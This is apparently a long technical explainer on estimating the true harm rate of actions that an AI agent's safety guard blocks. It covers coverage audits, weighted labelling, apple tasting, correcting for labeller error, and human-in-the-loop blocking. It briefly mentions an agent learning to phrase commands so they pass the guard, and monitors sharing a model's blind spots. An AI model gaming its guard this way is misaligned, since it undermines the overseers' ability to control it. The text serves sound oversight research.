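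If we treat these two judges as guards and negligence as harm, the formula puts the harm rate at 300 percent, although the true rate is 60 percent. The ranges still hold, because the two judges together give limits of 27 and 62 percent, which include the true rate.

Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, show that the dispute over monotonicity doesn't matter for some questions, such as what would happen if judges released everyone. Releasing everyone corresponds to removing the guard. In data from New York City, random assignment and the third condition above were enough to give an informative range of answers, which suggested that the newly released defendants would commit more misconduct than those whom judges already released.

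Kolesár and colleagues could say much less about a quota that made the strictest 90 percent of judges release as many people as the most lenient 10 percent do. The stricter judges might meet the quota by releasing people whom no judge had released before, and the data contain no outcomes for such people. To get a useful range, the researchers had to assume a limit on how often judges disagree, using records from panels of judges who had ruled on the same cases. An operator of software guards can measure disagreement directly by running both programs on every proposal and acting on only one verdict.

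Even where an exact answer is possible, a range may be more useful. Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, assigned them to ten simulated loan officers and hid the outcomes of the loans the officers refused. Models trained with the range predicted repayment better than models trained with the exact formula, even in simulations designed to satisfy the formula's condition. This is probably because the formula divides one uncertain difference by another, which makes it unstable.

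### When the comparison fails

The comparison can fail to reveal the bias when the guards miss the same kinds of harm. If two programs each block 90 percent of harmful actions and 5 percent of harmless ones, the harm rate in both logs is 1.16 percent, and both are equally wrong. Even guards that differ greatly in strictness can produce the same rate. A guard that blocks 95 percent of harmful actions and 52.5 percent of harmless ones also produces a rate of 1.16 percent.

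Non-random assignment can also hide the bias. Operators tend to put the strict guard on their most sensitive machines. If a third of the proposals on those machines were harmful, the harm rate in the strict guard's log would be 5.0 percent, almost the same as the laxer guard's 5.3 percent. If the strict guard were instead on the least sensitive machines, two guards that blocked at random could appear to block proposals based on danger.

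The third condition fails if a guard changes the agent's behaviour as well as blocking actions. Kolesár and colleagues note that judges may also set probation terms or fees, which can affect what defendants do later. Similarly, a software guard that explains its refusals may teach the agent to take more care for the rest of the session. The actions the guard allows will then do less harm, even if it blocks at random. Comparing only the first proposal in each task removes this effect within a session, but not the effect of lessons the agent keeps in memory between sessions.

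The comparison also requires allowing some harm. In the example, the laxer guard let through 40 more harmful actions than the strict one, and the difference was visible only because of those harms.

### Testing on known accidents

One way to check for the bias without having the agent do anything dangerous is to show it situations from real accidents, recorded by other agents or people, and ask how risky it considers the action that led to each accident. For example, the Wisconsin researchers tested driving models on recordings of collisions.

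A test of whether the agent recognises danger in advance needs accidents that the agent has not trained on, described only with information available beforehand. It also needs similar situations that ended well, because an agent that rates every action as dangerous would otherwise pass.

A correct estimate can look wrong on this test. If an action does harm in 10 percent of cases, an agent that estimates the risk at 10 percent is correct. But a collection of accidents contains only the harmful cases, so the agent seems to have missed all of them. It is fairer to check whether the agent gives higher estimates to the accident cases than to the matched safe ones, though this comparison is fair only if the two groups differed in some way that was visible in advance.

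A test on a small collection of accidents can miss many of an agent's failures. An agent that recognises all of 20 accidents could still miss up to 14 percent of similar ones, at 95 percent confidence. If it recognises all of 100, the limit is 3 percent. Collections of any size cannot test whether the agent recognises kinds of accident that nobody has recorded.

An operator without accident records can test the learning method by hiding known outcomes, as Mansouri did with the loans. Suppose the strict guard would block everything that the laxer one blocks. The operator gets the strict guard's verdicts on the 941 actions that ran under the laxer guard and hides the outcomes of the 76 that the strict guard would have blocked. An agent trained on the remaining 865 will estimate a harm rate of 1.16 percent, although the known rate among all 941 was 5.3 percent. This test reveals the method's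 error without causing new harm, but it provides no information about the 59 actions that both guards would block.

### Counting what never ran

The simplest check is a coverage audit, which counts how often each kind of action ran in each kind of situation. It shows where the agent's estimates aren't based on any observed outcomes, but it doesn't measure the bias. Suppose the 1,000 proposals in the running example divide as follows.

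| Kind of action | Proposed | Ran | Harms | Possible share of harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting a production server | 30 | 15 | 10 | 33% to 83% |
| Deleting production data | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0% to 100% |
| Everything else | 850 | 850 | 0 | 0% |

The overall range is still 1.0 to 14.5 percent, but the audit shows that deletions account for 12 of those 13.5 percentage points. The agent has a sound estimate for "everything else" but is using its experience with other commands to guess the risk of deletions.

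Real data can have gaps this large. Mansouri examined 390,644 loan applications made to LendingClub in 2012. In 180,903 of them (46 percent), the applicant had a recorded credit score below 660, and the company had made no loans to that group. Mansouri therefore had to extrapolate to these applicants from a model trained only on actual loans. Under that extrapolation, the model that looked best of three on the company's loans was the worst for all applicants.

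A table of counts becomes impractical when the log has many features. The auditor can then use the method in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, which trains a model to predict how likely people are to let each case through. The auditor can test the model's predictions against the log, which records a decision for every case, even those with no outcome.

The paper applied this to calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with more than 800 recorded features per call. The model found only a few calls that staff were almost certain to dismiss. In an altered version of the data, staff dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. A second model, trained on the remaining outcomes, then made serious errors that appeared only when the test included the dismissed calls.

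An audit should report how many times each action was run, not just whether it was run. If an action ran 15 times without harm, its harm rate could still be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After three harmless runs, it could be as high as 63 percent.

Empty groups can also result from how the auditor divides the cases, even if the guard never blocks anything. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, so 865 runs must leave at least 159 of them empty. These gaps are false alarms if the features have no bearing on danger. An empty group may also be harmless if the agent has other knowledge, such as a manual that explains what the command does.

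Broad groups can make coverage look adequate when it isn't. A log may contain fifteen production restarts, but if the guard allowed them only because the user had just confirmed that the server was idle, they don't show how risky it is to restart a busy server. An audit of the log also misses averted harms and avoided actions. To find the avoided actions, the auditor needs a list from outside the log, such as the full set of commands that the agent's tools accept.

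## Which blocked actions should be labelled, and how do the labels correct the estimate?

A coverage audit shows which kinds of action have no recorded outcomes. An operator can then collect some of the missing outcomes by letting through a few actions that the guard would have blocked and watching what happens. The operator can also get an outside label, for instance by asking an expert to read the command or by running it on a disposable copy of the machine.

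Letting blocked actions through reveals their actual outcomes but also causes harm. In the running example, 90 of the 135 blocked actions were harmful, so releasing 27 of the 135 at random would cause 18 harms on average, in addition to the 10 that got past the guard. An operator might accept this if each harm is small and easy to undo, such as a failed test. If a single harm could be disastrous, such as a deletion with no backup, only outside labels are acceptable. The calculations below work for both methods and assume that every label is correct.

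### Counting each label more than once

Suppose the operator picks 27 of the 135 blocked actions at random and obtains a label for each. Every blocked action had a one in five chance of being picked, so each labelled action counts as five. On average, 18 of the 27 are harmful, which count as 90. Adding the 10 harms already in the log gives 100 in 1,000 proposals, or 10.0 percent, which is the true rate.

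In general, let πᵢ be the chance that blocked action i gets a label. Let Lᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the action would do harm. With N proposals in total, the estimated harm rate is

[harms in the log + sum of (Lᵢ × Yᵢ / πᵢ) over all blocked actions] / N.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. A harmful action with a one in five chance of a label adds 5 to the sum one time in five and 0 otherwise, so on average it adds 1, the correct amount. A harmless action always adds 0. In symbols, the average contribution is πᵢ × Yᵢ / πᵢ = Yᵢ.

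Each blocked action's chance of being labelled can depend on anything the operator knows beforehand, including how suspicious the guard was. But the operator must know every chance, and none can be zero. *UPAL* (2011), a method for choosing which cases to label, comes with a proof that its weighted estimate is unbiased under the same condition. Weighting the labels this way is inverse probability weighting again, but the operator sets the chances instead of inferring them from the guard's past decisions, so it doesn't matter if the guard used information that the log omits.

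A single batch can still be unlucky. With 15 harmful actions among the 27 labels the estimate would be 8.5 percent, and with 21 it would be 11.5 percent. The standard error is

(135 / 1,000) × √[(1 − 27/135) × 0.224 / 27] = 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points, where 0.224 is the variance of harm among the blocked actions. The log alone allowed any rate from 1.0 to 14.5 percent, and 27 labels typically narrow that to about 7.8 to 12.2 percent. With 54 labels the standard error would be 0.7 points, and with all 135 it would be zero. These figures apply to this batch of 1,000 proposals. As an estimate of the long-run rate, the result has a standard error of about 1.5 points, because the batch is itself a sample.

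The agent also has to use the weights when it retrains. If it adds the 27 labelled actions to its log as ordinary cases, it will have 28 harms in 892 cases and estimate the risk at 3.1 percent. Most of the bias remains, even though the operator chose the actions at random and every label is correct.

The overall rate can be accurate while the estimates for particular kinds of action are poor. In the coverage audit, the blocked actions were 120 deletions and 15 production restarts, so a random sample of 27 will include about 24 deletions and three restarts. If two thirds of each kind are harmful, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for the blocked deletions and about 25 for the blocked restarts. An operator who needs both estimates should sample each kind separately.

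### Labelling only the worst-looking cases

Experts have limited time, but showing them only the most suspicious actions can leave the estimate wrong. Suppose the guard gives each action a suspicion score, and the 27 blocked actions with the highest scores are all harmful. The operator could use these labels in several ways, but none gives the true rate of 10 percent.

| Treatment of the 27 labels | Calculation | Estimated harm rate |
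|---|---|---|
| Assume the other 108 blocked actions are just as harmful | 145 / 1,000 | 14.5% |
| Add the 27 to the log as ordinary cases | 37 / 892 | 4.1% |
| Count the other 108 as harmless | 37 / 1,000 | 3.7% |

Weighting can't fix this, because the other 108 actions had no chance of a label. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show that the estimate falls short by the total harm among the cases left out, divided by the number of all cases. Here that is 63 harms in 1,000 proposals, or 6.3 percentage points. Beygelzimer (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, warns that a learner that picks informative cases without correcting for its choice may never reach the best model, even with unlimited labels.

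Farquhar and colleagues suggest a simple remedy, which is to pick a case at random with a small probability and otherwise follow the preferred rule. Every case then has some chance of selection. If the operator picks cases one at a time and never repeats one, the chances change after each pick, and simply dividing by them gives a biased result. For the mth of M labels from a pool of N cases, the correct weight is

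v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1],

where q is the chance that this pick would fall on this case. The average of v × Y over the labelled cases is then an unbiased estimate of the harmful share. For the first of 27 picks from 135 actions, an action with a 2 percent chance gets a weight of 0.49, and one with a 0.2 percent chance gets 3.2. If every pick is purely random, all the weights are 1.

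The same paper found that these weights helped when training simple models such as linear regression, but could be useless or harmful for neural networks, where the bias from choosing informative cases sometimes helped the model generalise. An operator might therefore use the weights to estimate a harm rate but train a neural network without them. This finding doesn't justify ignoring the guard's selection, because the experiments started from a pool in which any case could get a label.

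*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) shows how much weighting can change an estimate. The researchers looked for security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that extend what an AI agent can do. Skills with code made up 11.5 percent of the full collection, but the researchers raised their share to 40 percent in the sample. In the raw sample, 38.7 percent of skills had a flaw. After weighting, the figure fell to 27.3 percent, close to the 26.1 percent that an automated scan found in the full collection.

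### Choosing cases when harms are rare

Most blocked actions in the running example are harmful, so even a small random sample contains many harmful ones. Harmful actions are harder to find when a guard also blocks thousands of harmless ones. Suppose a guard has blocked 10,000 actions, 100 of which would have done harm, and the operator can label only 300 of the 10,000.

| Kind of action | Blocked | Harmful | Hours lost per harm |
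|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 9,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar commands | 900 | 81 | 1 |
| Data deletions | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The harmful actions would have cost 1,090 hours in total, 1,000 of them through deletions. The operator could choose cases in three ways:

- **At random.** Every action has the same 3 percent chance.
- **By uncertainty.** Each kind gets labels in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its harm rate. This factor is largest when harm is as likely as not.
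- **By severity.** The operator also multiplies by the hours lost per harm. This calls for more labels on deletions than there are deletions, so the operator labels all 100 and divides the other 200 labels by uncertainty.

With the right weights, all three methods are unbiased, but their standard errors differ greatly.

| Method | Labels for edits, commands and deletions | Standard error for the 100 harms | Standard error for the 1,090 hours |
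|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 270, 27 and 3 | 57 | 1,800 |
| Uncertainty | 149, 135 and 16 | 32 | 690 |
| Severity | 105, 95 and 100 | 37 | 37 |

A random sample contains only three harmful actions on average, and nearly three quarters of such samples contain no harmful deletion. Choosing which actions to label by uncertainty gives the most accurate count of harms, while choosing by severity gives a slightly less accurate count but a far better estimate of the damage. The damage usually matters more to an operator.

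In practice the operator has to guess the harm rates. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that the ideal way to count defects would be to label mainly the defective cases, which requires already knowing the labels. It recommends dividing cases into groups and also using scores within each group, because the groups give some protection when the scores are poor.

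Bad guesses don't bias the weighted estimate, but they can make it erratic. Under the uncertainty method, each labelled routine edit counts about 60 times. In 86 percent of batches, none of the labelled edits is harmful, so the estimate misses all nine harmful edits. Most other batches have one labelled harmful edit, which the estimate counts as 60.

Researchers face the same problem when they measure rare failures of language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes altering a model so that it fails more often, then weighting the results to recover the original failure rate. If the altered model still rarely produces some kind of failure, the few examples get extreme weights and the estimate becomes unstable. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds that a batch of practical size may contain none of these failures.

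Choosing which blocked actions to label by uncertainty is especially risky when the agent supplies the harm estimates, because survivorship bias distorts them. Suppose the guard has blocked nearly every harmful deletion, and the agent now estimates that only 0.01 percent of deletions are harmful. The uncertainty method would then give deletions about one label in every two batches, fewer than any other kind of action, even though the agent's error about deletions is the most serious. The operator can prevent this by setting a minimum probability of labelling for every kind of action, regardless of the agent's estimates.

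### Apple tasting

An agent that works continuously has to decide on each action as it comes up, without waiting for a complete batch. Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, study a learner that accepts or rejects items one at a time and gets only one-sided feedback. Accepting a bad item and rejecting a good one both count as mistakes. For an agent, accepting a bad item means running a harmful action.

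Their method starts with an ordinary learner, designed to see every outcome. Suppose this learner would make at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong rejections. Over T rounds, the apple-tasting version follows its advice, except that it accepts each item the learner would reject with probability

√(M₋ / T).

It updates the learner only when it sees an outcome. The expected number of mistakes is at most

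M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, include a short proof, which adds up three kinds of mistake:

1. The learner itself makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances.
2. Random tasting accepts at most T × √(M₋ / T), or √(T × M₋), items on average. In the worst case they are all bad.
3. A wrong rejection teaches the learner something only if random tasting overrules it, which happens on average once in √(T / M₋) tries. The learner needs at most M₋ such lessons, so it makes at most about √(T × M₋) wrong rejections before it has had them all.

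For example, if T is 10,000, M₋ is 4 and M₊ is 10, the agent runs 2 percent of the actions it would otherwise refuse and makes at most 410 mistakes on average. Up to 200 of these are harmful actions that ran only because of the random tasting.

The 2 percent tasting chance balances harmful runs against wrong refusals, assuming both are equally bad. If a harmful run is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the same calculation gives a tasting chance of 0.2 percent. The agent then causes at most 20 harms through tasting, but may wrongly refuse up to 2,000 harmless actions.

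The proof assumes that at least one of the learner's candidate rules is right about every item. Raman and colleagues also give a method for when no rule is perfect. It accepts every item with at least a small probability and divides each observed error by the chance of seeing it, just as an operator weights labels. With 100 candidate rules and 10,000 rounds, the minimum probability is 1.5 percent, and on average the method makes at most 644 more mistakes than the best rule.

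Raman and colleagues prove that when some rule is perfect, what the learner already knows determines whether the number of unavoidable mistakes stays constant as T grows, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T. The number stays constant, for example, if the agent knows that every command but one is safe, because it can run everything until the first harm identifies the dangerous command.

If only one command is safe, the agent can refuse each command until it has come up √T times, where T is the number of rounds, and then try it. In 10,000 rounds, at most 100 commands can come up 100 times each, so the agent makes at most about 100 harmful trials. It also wrongly refuses the safe command at most 100 times. No method can guarantee fewer than about 12 mistakes in this case.

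Random tasting can do worse in practice than a simple greedy strategy, as it did in a spam-filtering study by Sculley that Jiang and colleagues cite. Their own adaptive method favours uncertain cases and makes no random choices. To bring its average loss down to ε, it needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/ε². For a learner that accepts everything for an initial period and then fixes its rule, the guarantee requires a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many rounds with the adaptive method and eight times as many with the fixed rule.

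An initial period of accepting everything has an advantage if applicants can change their features to win approval. Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023) note in *Strategic Apple Tasting* that applicants have no reason to do so while the decision-maker accepts everyone, so the data from that period are undistorted. The same could apply to an agent that has learned to phrase its commands to pass the guard.

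### Tasting by asking an expert

An agent can also use apple tasting to decide when to request an outside label, so that a wrong guess takes up an expert's time instead of causing harm. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) applied it this way to language tasks such as finding names in sentences. The system had an unreliable source of labels that was easy to query and an expert whose labels took more effort to get. A separate model predicted when the two would disagree, and the system normally asked the expert only in those cases. When the model wrongly predicted agreement, the system usually didn't ask the expert and so couldn't detect the mistake.

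To correct such mistakes, the system sometimes asked the expert even when the model predicted agreement. The basic probability was

√((m + 1) / t),

where m is the number of mistakes found so far and t the number of items checked. After 100 checks without a mistake, the system asks about 10 percent of these items, and after 100 checks with three mistakes it asks about 20 percent. The researchers adjusted this rule to ask more often when one label was much more common than the others. On three tasks, the system needed far fewer expert labels than a method that always asked, with similar or better accuracy, although the expert was simulated. For an agent, the guard could be the cheap source and a human reviewer the expert.

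An operator with a stored log of blocked actions can also choose which to examine first. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study a learner that sees all n items at the start and picks their order. Suppose deletions above some unknown size do harm. The learner can start with the smallest deletion, work upwards and stop at the first harmful one, so it makes only one mistake, whereas an adversary that chose the order could force a number of mistakes proportional to n.

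Devale and colleagues prove that, when some rule is perfect, the number of unavoidable mistakes either stays constant, grows no faster than log n, grows roughly like √n or grows in proportion to n. Choosing the order does not always help much. For example, if there are 100 kinds of command with 100 copies of each, and at most one kind is safe, any learner must expect at least 66 mistakes among the 10,000 commands in the worst case.

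Another advantage of a stored log is that the answers can't change in response to the learner's choices. For such logs, the paper gives a method that accepts a random sample of about √(d × n) items, fits a rule to the results and applies it to the rest. Here n is the number of items and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the possible rules are. The expected number of mistakes is at most 2√(d × n) + 1. With d = 1 and 10,000 blocked actions, the operator would need 100 labels and expect at most 201 mistakes. Up to 100 of these would be harmful actions in the sample, which do no damage if the labels come from an outside source.

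### When is a risky trial worth its cost?

Apple-tasting guarantees cover the worst case. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) instead derives the best policy for a decision-maker who starts with a prior and values future rewards. All cases share the same unknown chance of success. The decision-maker again sees outcomes only for accepted cases, and rejecting a case earns nothing.

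Suppose an agent gains 1 point from a harmless run of an action and loses 4 from a harmful one, and each opportunity counts 1 percent less than the one before. The action is worth running only if its harm rate is below 20 percent. At first the agent considers every harm rate equally likely, so it expects to lose 1.5 points on the first run. It should still run the action, because it can stop if the action causes harm. One simple plan is to stop if any of the first seven runs is harmful, and otherwise to keep running the action forever. This plan earns about 3.4 points on average.

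Wei measures rewards so that a success earns 1 − c and a failure costs c, which makes c equal to 0.8 in this example. Let p̂ be the estimated chance of success, γ the discount factor and V the value of acting optimally from then on. Accepting the next case is worth

p̂ − c + γ × [p̂ × V(after a success) + (1 − p̂) × V(after a failure)].

The best policy accepts as long as this is above zero. The first part, p̂ − c, is the expected reward from the case itself, and the rest is the value of being able to decide with more evidence. Wei proves that this policy is equivalent to accepting when p̂ is above a threshold. The threshold starts below c, never falls as evidence accumulates, and approaches c in the long run. In the example, an estimate of 50 percent is high enough for the first run, but the agent should stop if the estimate is still 50 percent after 1,000 runs, because further runs are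 very unlikely to change its decision.

Once this policy stops accepting actions, it never starts again, so even an optimal agent may wrongly reject a good action forever. If the agent is maximising only its average reward over an unlimited future, it should instead always keep some chance of accepting, because any limited number of trials has a negligible effect on that average. Wei describes this as work in progress and leaves cases with different features to later research.

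The severity of a harm determines whether trying an action makes sense. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that an action is always harmless, and thinks that otherwise it always does harm. A single run would settle the question, and if the action is harmless, all the runs together are worth 100 points. If a harm loses the agent 4 points, trying the action gains 89.6 points on average. If a harm loses it 10,000 points, trying the action loses 910 on average. A correct outside label would settle the question without the harm, so the agent could expect 90 points in either case. The label therefore adds only 0.4 points when the harm is small, but the full 90 when it is large, because without the label the agent does best not to try the action.

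## How reliable and how costly are outside labels?

A correct outside label is most valuable when a trial could end in disaster, but labels are sometimes wrong. An expert who reads a blocked command can only predict what it would have done. A label based on a real outcome can also mislead if the outcome comes from another machine or from a collection that contains only accidents.

### Outcomes and opinions

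Outside labels come from five main sources.

| Source | What it measures | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts | An opinion about the outcome | Experts' time | People miss dangers or repeat the guard's reasons |
| Simulation | An outcome in an imitation of the world | Building the imitation | It may leave out whatever makes the action harmful |
| Controlled trials | A real outcome | Harm during the trial | Few cases, often under gentler conditions |
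| Accident records | A real outcome | Collecting and checking reports | Only the cases that went wrong |
| Other agents' logs | A real outcome | Access to the logs | Different tasks, or the same guard |

A disposable copy of a machine shows which files a command deletes, but not whether a colleague needed them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) considered it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, partly because people change their strategy in response to an AI system. A learned world model can also serve as a simulator, but if it was trained on the agent's own log, it has the same survivorship bias and its predictions are not outside labels.

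An operator can avoid this problem by letting a few blocked actions run in controlled trials, but any safeguards that limit the damage can affect the result. For example, a deletion that does no lasting harm when there is a fresh backup may be disastrous without one.

Accident records show that an action can do harm, but not how often it does. Fifty reports of lost data mean a harm rate of 50 percent if people ran the command 100 times, but 0.05 percent if they ran it 100,000 times. Other agents' logs also include the harmless runs, but they help estimate the rate only if those agents carried out the actions that this agent's guard blocks. The logs of a hundred copies behind the same guard therefore add very little.

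### What a labeller's mistakes do to the estimate

Suppose an expert labels all 135 blocked actions in the running example, recognising 80 percent of the harmful ones and clearing 90 percent of the harmless ones. The expert flags 72 of the 90 harmful actions and, on average, 4.5 of the 45 harmless ones. With the 10 harms already in the log, the total is 86.5 in 1,000, so the estimated harm rate is 8.65 percent instead of the true 10 percent.

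An operator who knows the expert's error rates can correct this. Sensitivity is the share of harmful actions that the labeller flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that the labeller clears. If q is the true share of blocked actions that are harmful, then

flagged share = sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q).

Solving for q gives

q = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

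Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. The expert flagged 76.5 of 135 actions, or 56.7 percent. The formula gives (0.567 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7 = 66.7 percent, or 90 of the 135. Adding the 10 logged harms brings the estimate back to 10 percent.

The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels, so an agent that trains on those labels will still learn that 18 harmful commands are safe. The corrected total is also less certain than one based on perfect labels. If the expert's mistakes are independent, its standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, even though every blocked action has a label. The standard error rises to about 1 point if the operator measured the expert's error rates on only 50 harmful and 50 harmless commands.

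Missed flaws and false alarms sometimes nearly cancel out. The automated scan in *Agent Skills in the Wild* had a sensitivity of 82.5 percent and a specificity of 94.2 percent on 200 skills that the researchers had checked. Correcting for these errors raised the estimated share of skills with a security flaw from 26.1 to just 26.5 percent, because the flawed skills the scan missed only slightly outnumbered the sound ones it flagged.

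False alarms distort the count most when harm is rare. The guard from the previous section blocked 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The same expert would flag 80 of the harmful actions and 990 of the harmless ones, so the raw count would be more than ten times too high. The formula recovers the 100, but only if the error rates are almost exactly right. If the operator believes that the specificity is 91 percent instead of 90, the formula gives 239 harmful actions, and at 89 percent it gives −43.

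In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about COVID-19 surveys, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticise the method for often giving negative estimates and for treating a test's accuracy as known when researchers have only estimated it. An operator could reduce these problems by running the 1,070 flagged commands on a disposable copy of the machine. If the copy revealed the 80 truly harmful ones, dividing 80 by the sensitivity of 80 percent would give an estimate of 100 harmful commands, and a one-point error in the sensitivity would change that estimate by only about one.

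The expert's mistakes also make the difference between kinds of action look smaller. If 60 percent of deletions and 10 percent of edits are harmful, the expert flags 52 and 17 percent, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 35. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, derives this effect for comparisons between two collections of molecules and states that false positives shrink the difference most when true cases are rare.

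### Do the error rates apply to blocked actions?

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, suggest that the largest barrier to using the correction may be a lack of good information about error rates. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) in an East African survey tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty arises because the study that measured the test's specificity included only 32 people without HIV.

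Correcting for label errors also requires that the error rates measured on a sample apply to the remaining cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether the two items in each of 65,704 pairs, drawn from reviews of scientific papers, were similar. The researchers measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs and acknowledge that their correction assumes the same rates for all the others.

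This assumption is doubtful for blocked actions. The guard's 45 false alarms look dangerous, so an expert may find them harder to clear than ordinary harmless commands. Suppose the expert clears 90 percent of ordinary harmless commands but only 40 percent of these. The expert flags 72 harmful and 27 harmless actions. An operator who corrects with the 90 percent figure will estimate the overall harm rate at 13.2 percent, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 10.9 percent. It is therefore better to measure the expert's accuracy on blocked actions, for instance by running a random sample of them on a disposable copy.

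Human labellers may be much less accurate than the expert in these examples. In Anthropic's controlled test, paid testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a sensitivity of about 14 percent. People who approve commands in the middle of a task are probably less careful than experts hired to label them, but this result is still a reason to measure labellers' accuracy before relying on their labels.

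### Labellers who copy the guard

A labeller who always accepts the guard's explanation will flag all 135 blocked actions. The estimate will then be 14.5 percent, the same as if the operator had counted every block as a harm, regardless of how many of the blocked actions were actually harmful.

No correction can help here, because among blocked actions such a labeller has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of zero. The correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which in this case is zero. Edwards and colleagues explain that a measurement gives no information about the true rate if it is equally likely to be positive for true cases and other cases.

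Partial copying is harder to notice. Suppose the expert accepts the guard's verdict on half of the blocked actions and judges the rest independently, with the usual 80 and 90 percent accuracy. The expert flags about 106 actions, and the standard correction raises the estimated harm rate to 14.2 percent. This seems to independently confirm that nearly every block was right, even though a third were false alarms.

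Operators can make a labeller less likely to copy the guard's verdict by hiding it and mixing blocked actions with others that ran. The labeller should still see the facts behind the verdict, such as a folder containing the only backup, because those facts affect the outcome and someone can check them. Hiding the verdict may not help if the labeller is a program built on the same AI model as the guard, since it may make the same mistake on its own.

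A labeller that never flags anything is equally uninformative, with a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100 percent. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), the automatic pass-or-fail check for an AI agent that takes food and drink orders flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

The AI model that scored the conversations often detected the problems, and it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation, and the system filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because the scoring form had no suitable category. None of the notes affected the pass-or-fail check, which depended only on technical failures and a few fixed rules. This was a small study of one company's agent, but it shows that a label can omit a correct judgment made during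 scoring.

### Turning interventions into labels

Labels take less extra effort if they are a by-product of guarding the agent. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes such a guard for a simulated agent that moves around a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to enter a pit, a person blocks the move, and the agent receives a large penalty and stays where it is. The agent gets no signal that a person stepped in, so it records the person's judgment as if it were an outcome of the move.

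Abel and colleagues also prove that such a person can be useful without being fully accurate. Suppose the person's estimates of each action's value are wrong by at most 1 point. If the person blocks every action that looks more than 2 points worse than the best-looking one, the truly best action always remains available. Every action that gets through is at most 4 points worse than the best, assuming good choices afterwards. However, keeping errors within 1 point is demanding if a disaster loses thousands of points.

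Saunders and colleagues tried this approach with agents learning three Atari games. For about the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The system recorded each situation, the action the agent proposed, and whether the person blocked it. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the blocking decisions, and it took over from the person for another 12 to 24 hours, with the agent running at full speed.

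The experiments tested one kind of catastrophe in each game. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Agents without a guard caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with the guard caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and their death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The learned guard still missed some situations that were unlike its training examples.

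A comparison group received the penalties but no blocking after the initial period. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes, and in Pong the cause was the kind of forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. In Pong, the learned guard also blocked every catastrophe by several agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

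The labels in this experiment were opinions by design, since a catastrophe was whatever the overseer considered unacceptable. They were also unusually easy to give, because the researchers chose only catastrophes that a person could see coming and avert at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to label, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

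Even so, some labels were wrong. With an early guard for Road Runner, the death rate rose to 0.002 per frame. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the rate to 0.0001. So checking existing labels may take less work than collecting new ones as a way to improve a guard.

### Why a careful agent is expensive to label

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

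C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each one that shows a catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the guard needs as examples. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the guard needed 120 examples. Multiplying these gives about four hours.

Labelling took little time only because the agent was reckless at first. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 showed an attempt to enter it. Had the researchers started with an agent that already avoided the zone, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of nonstop watching, or nearly a year of eight-hour days. Labelling can therefore take longer when an agent learns quickly, because it soon stops producing examples of the danger.

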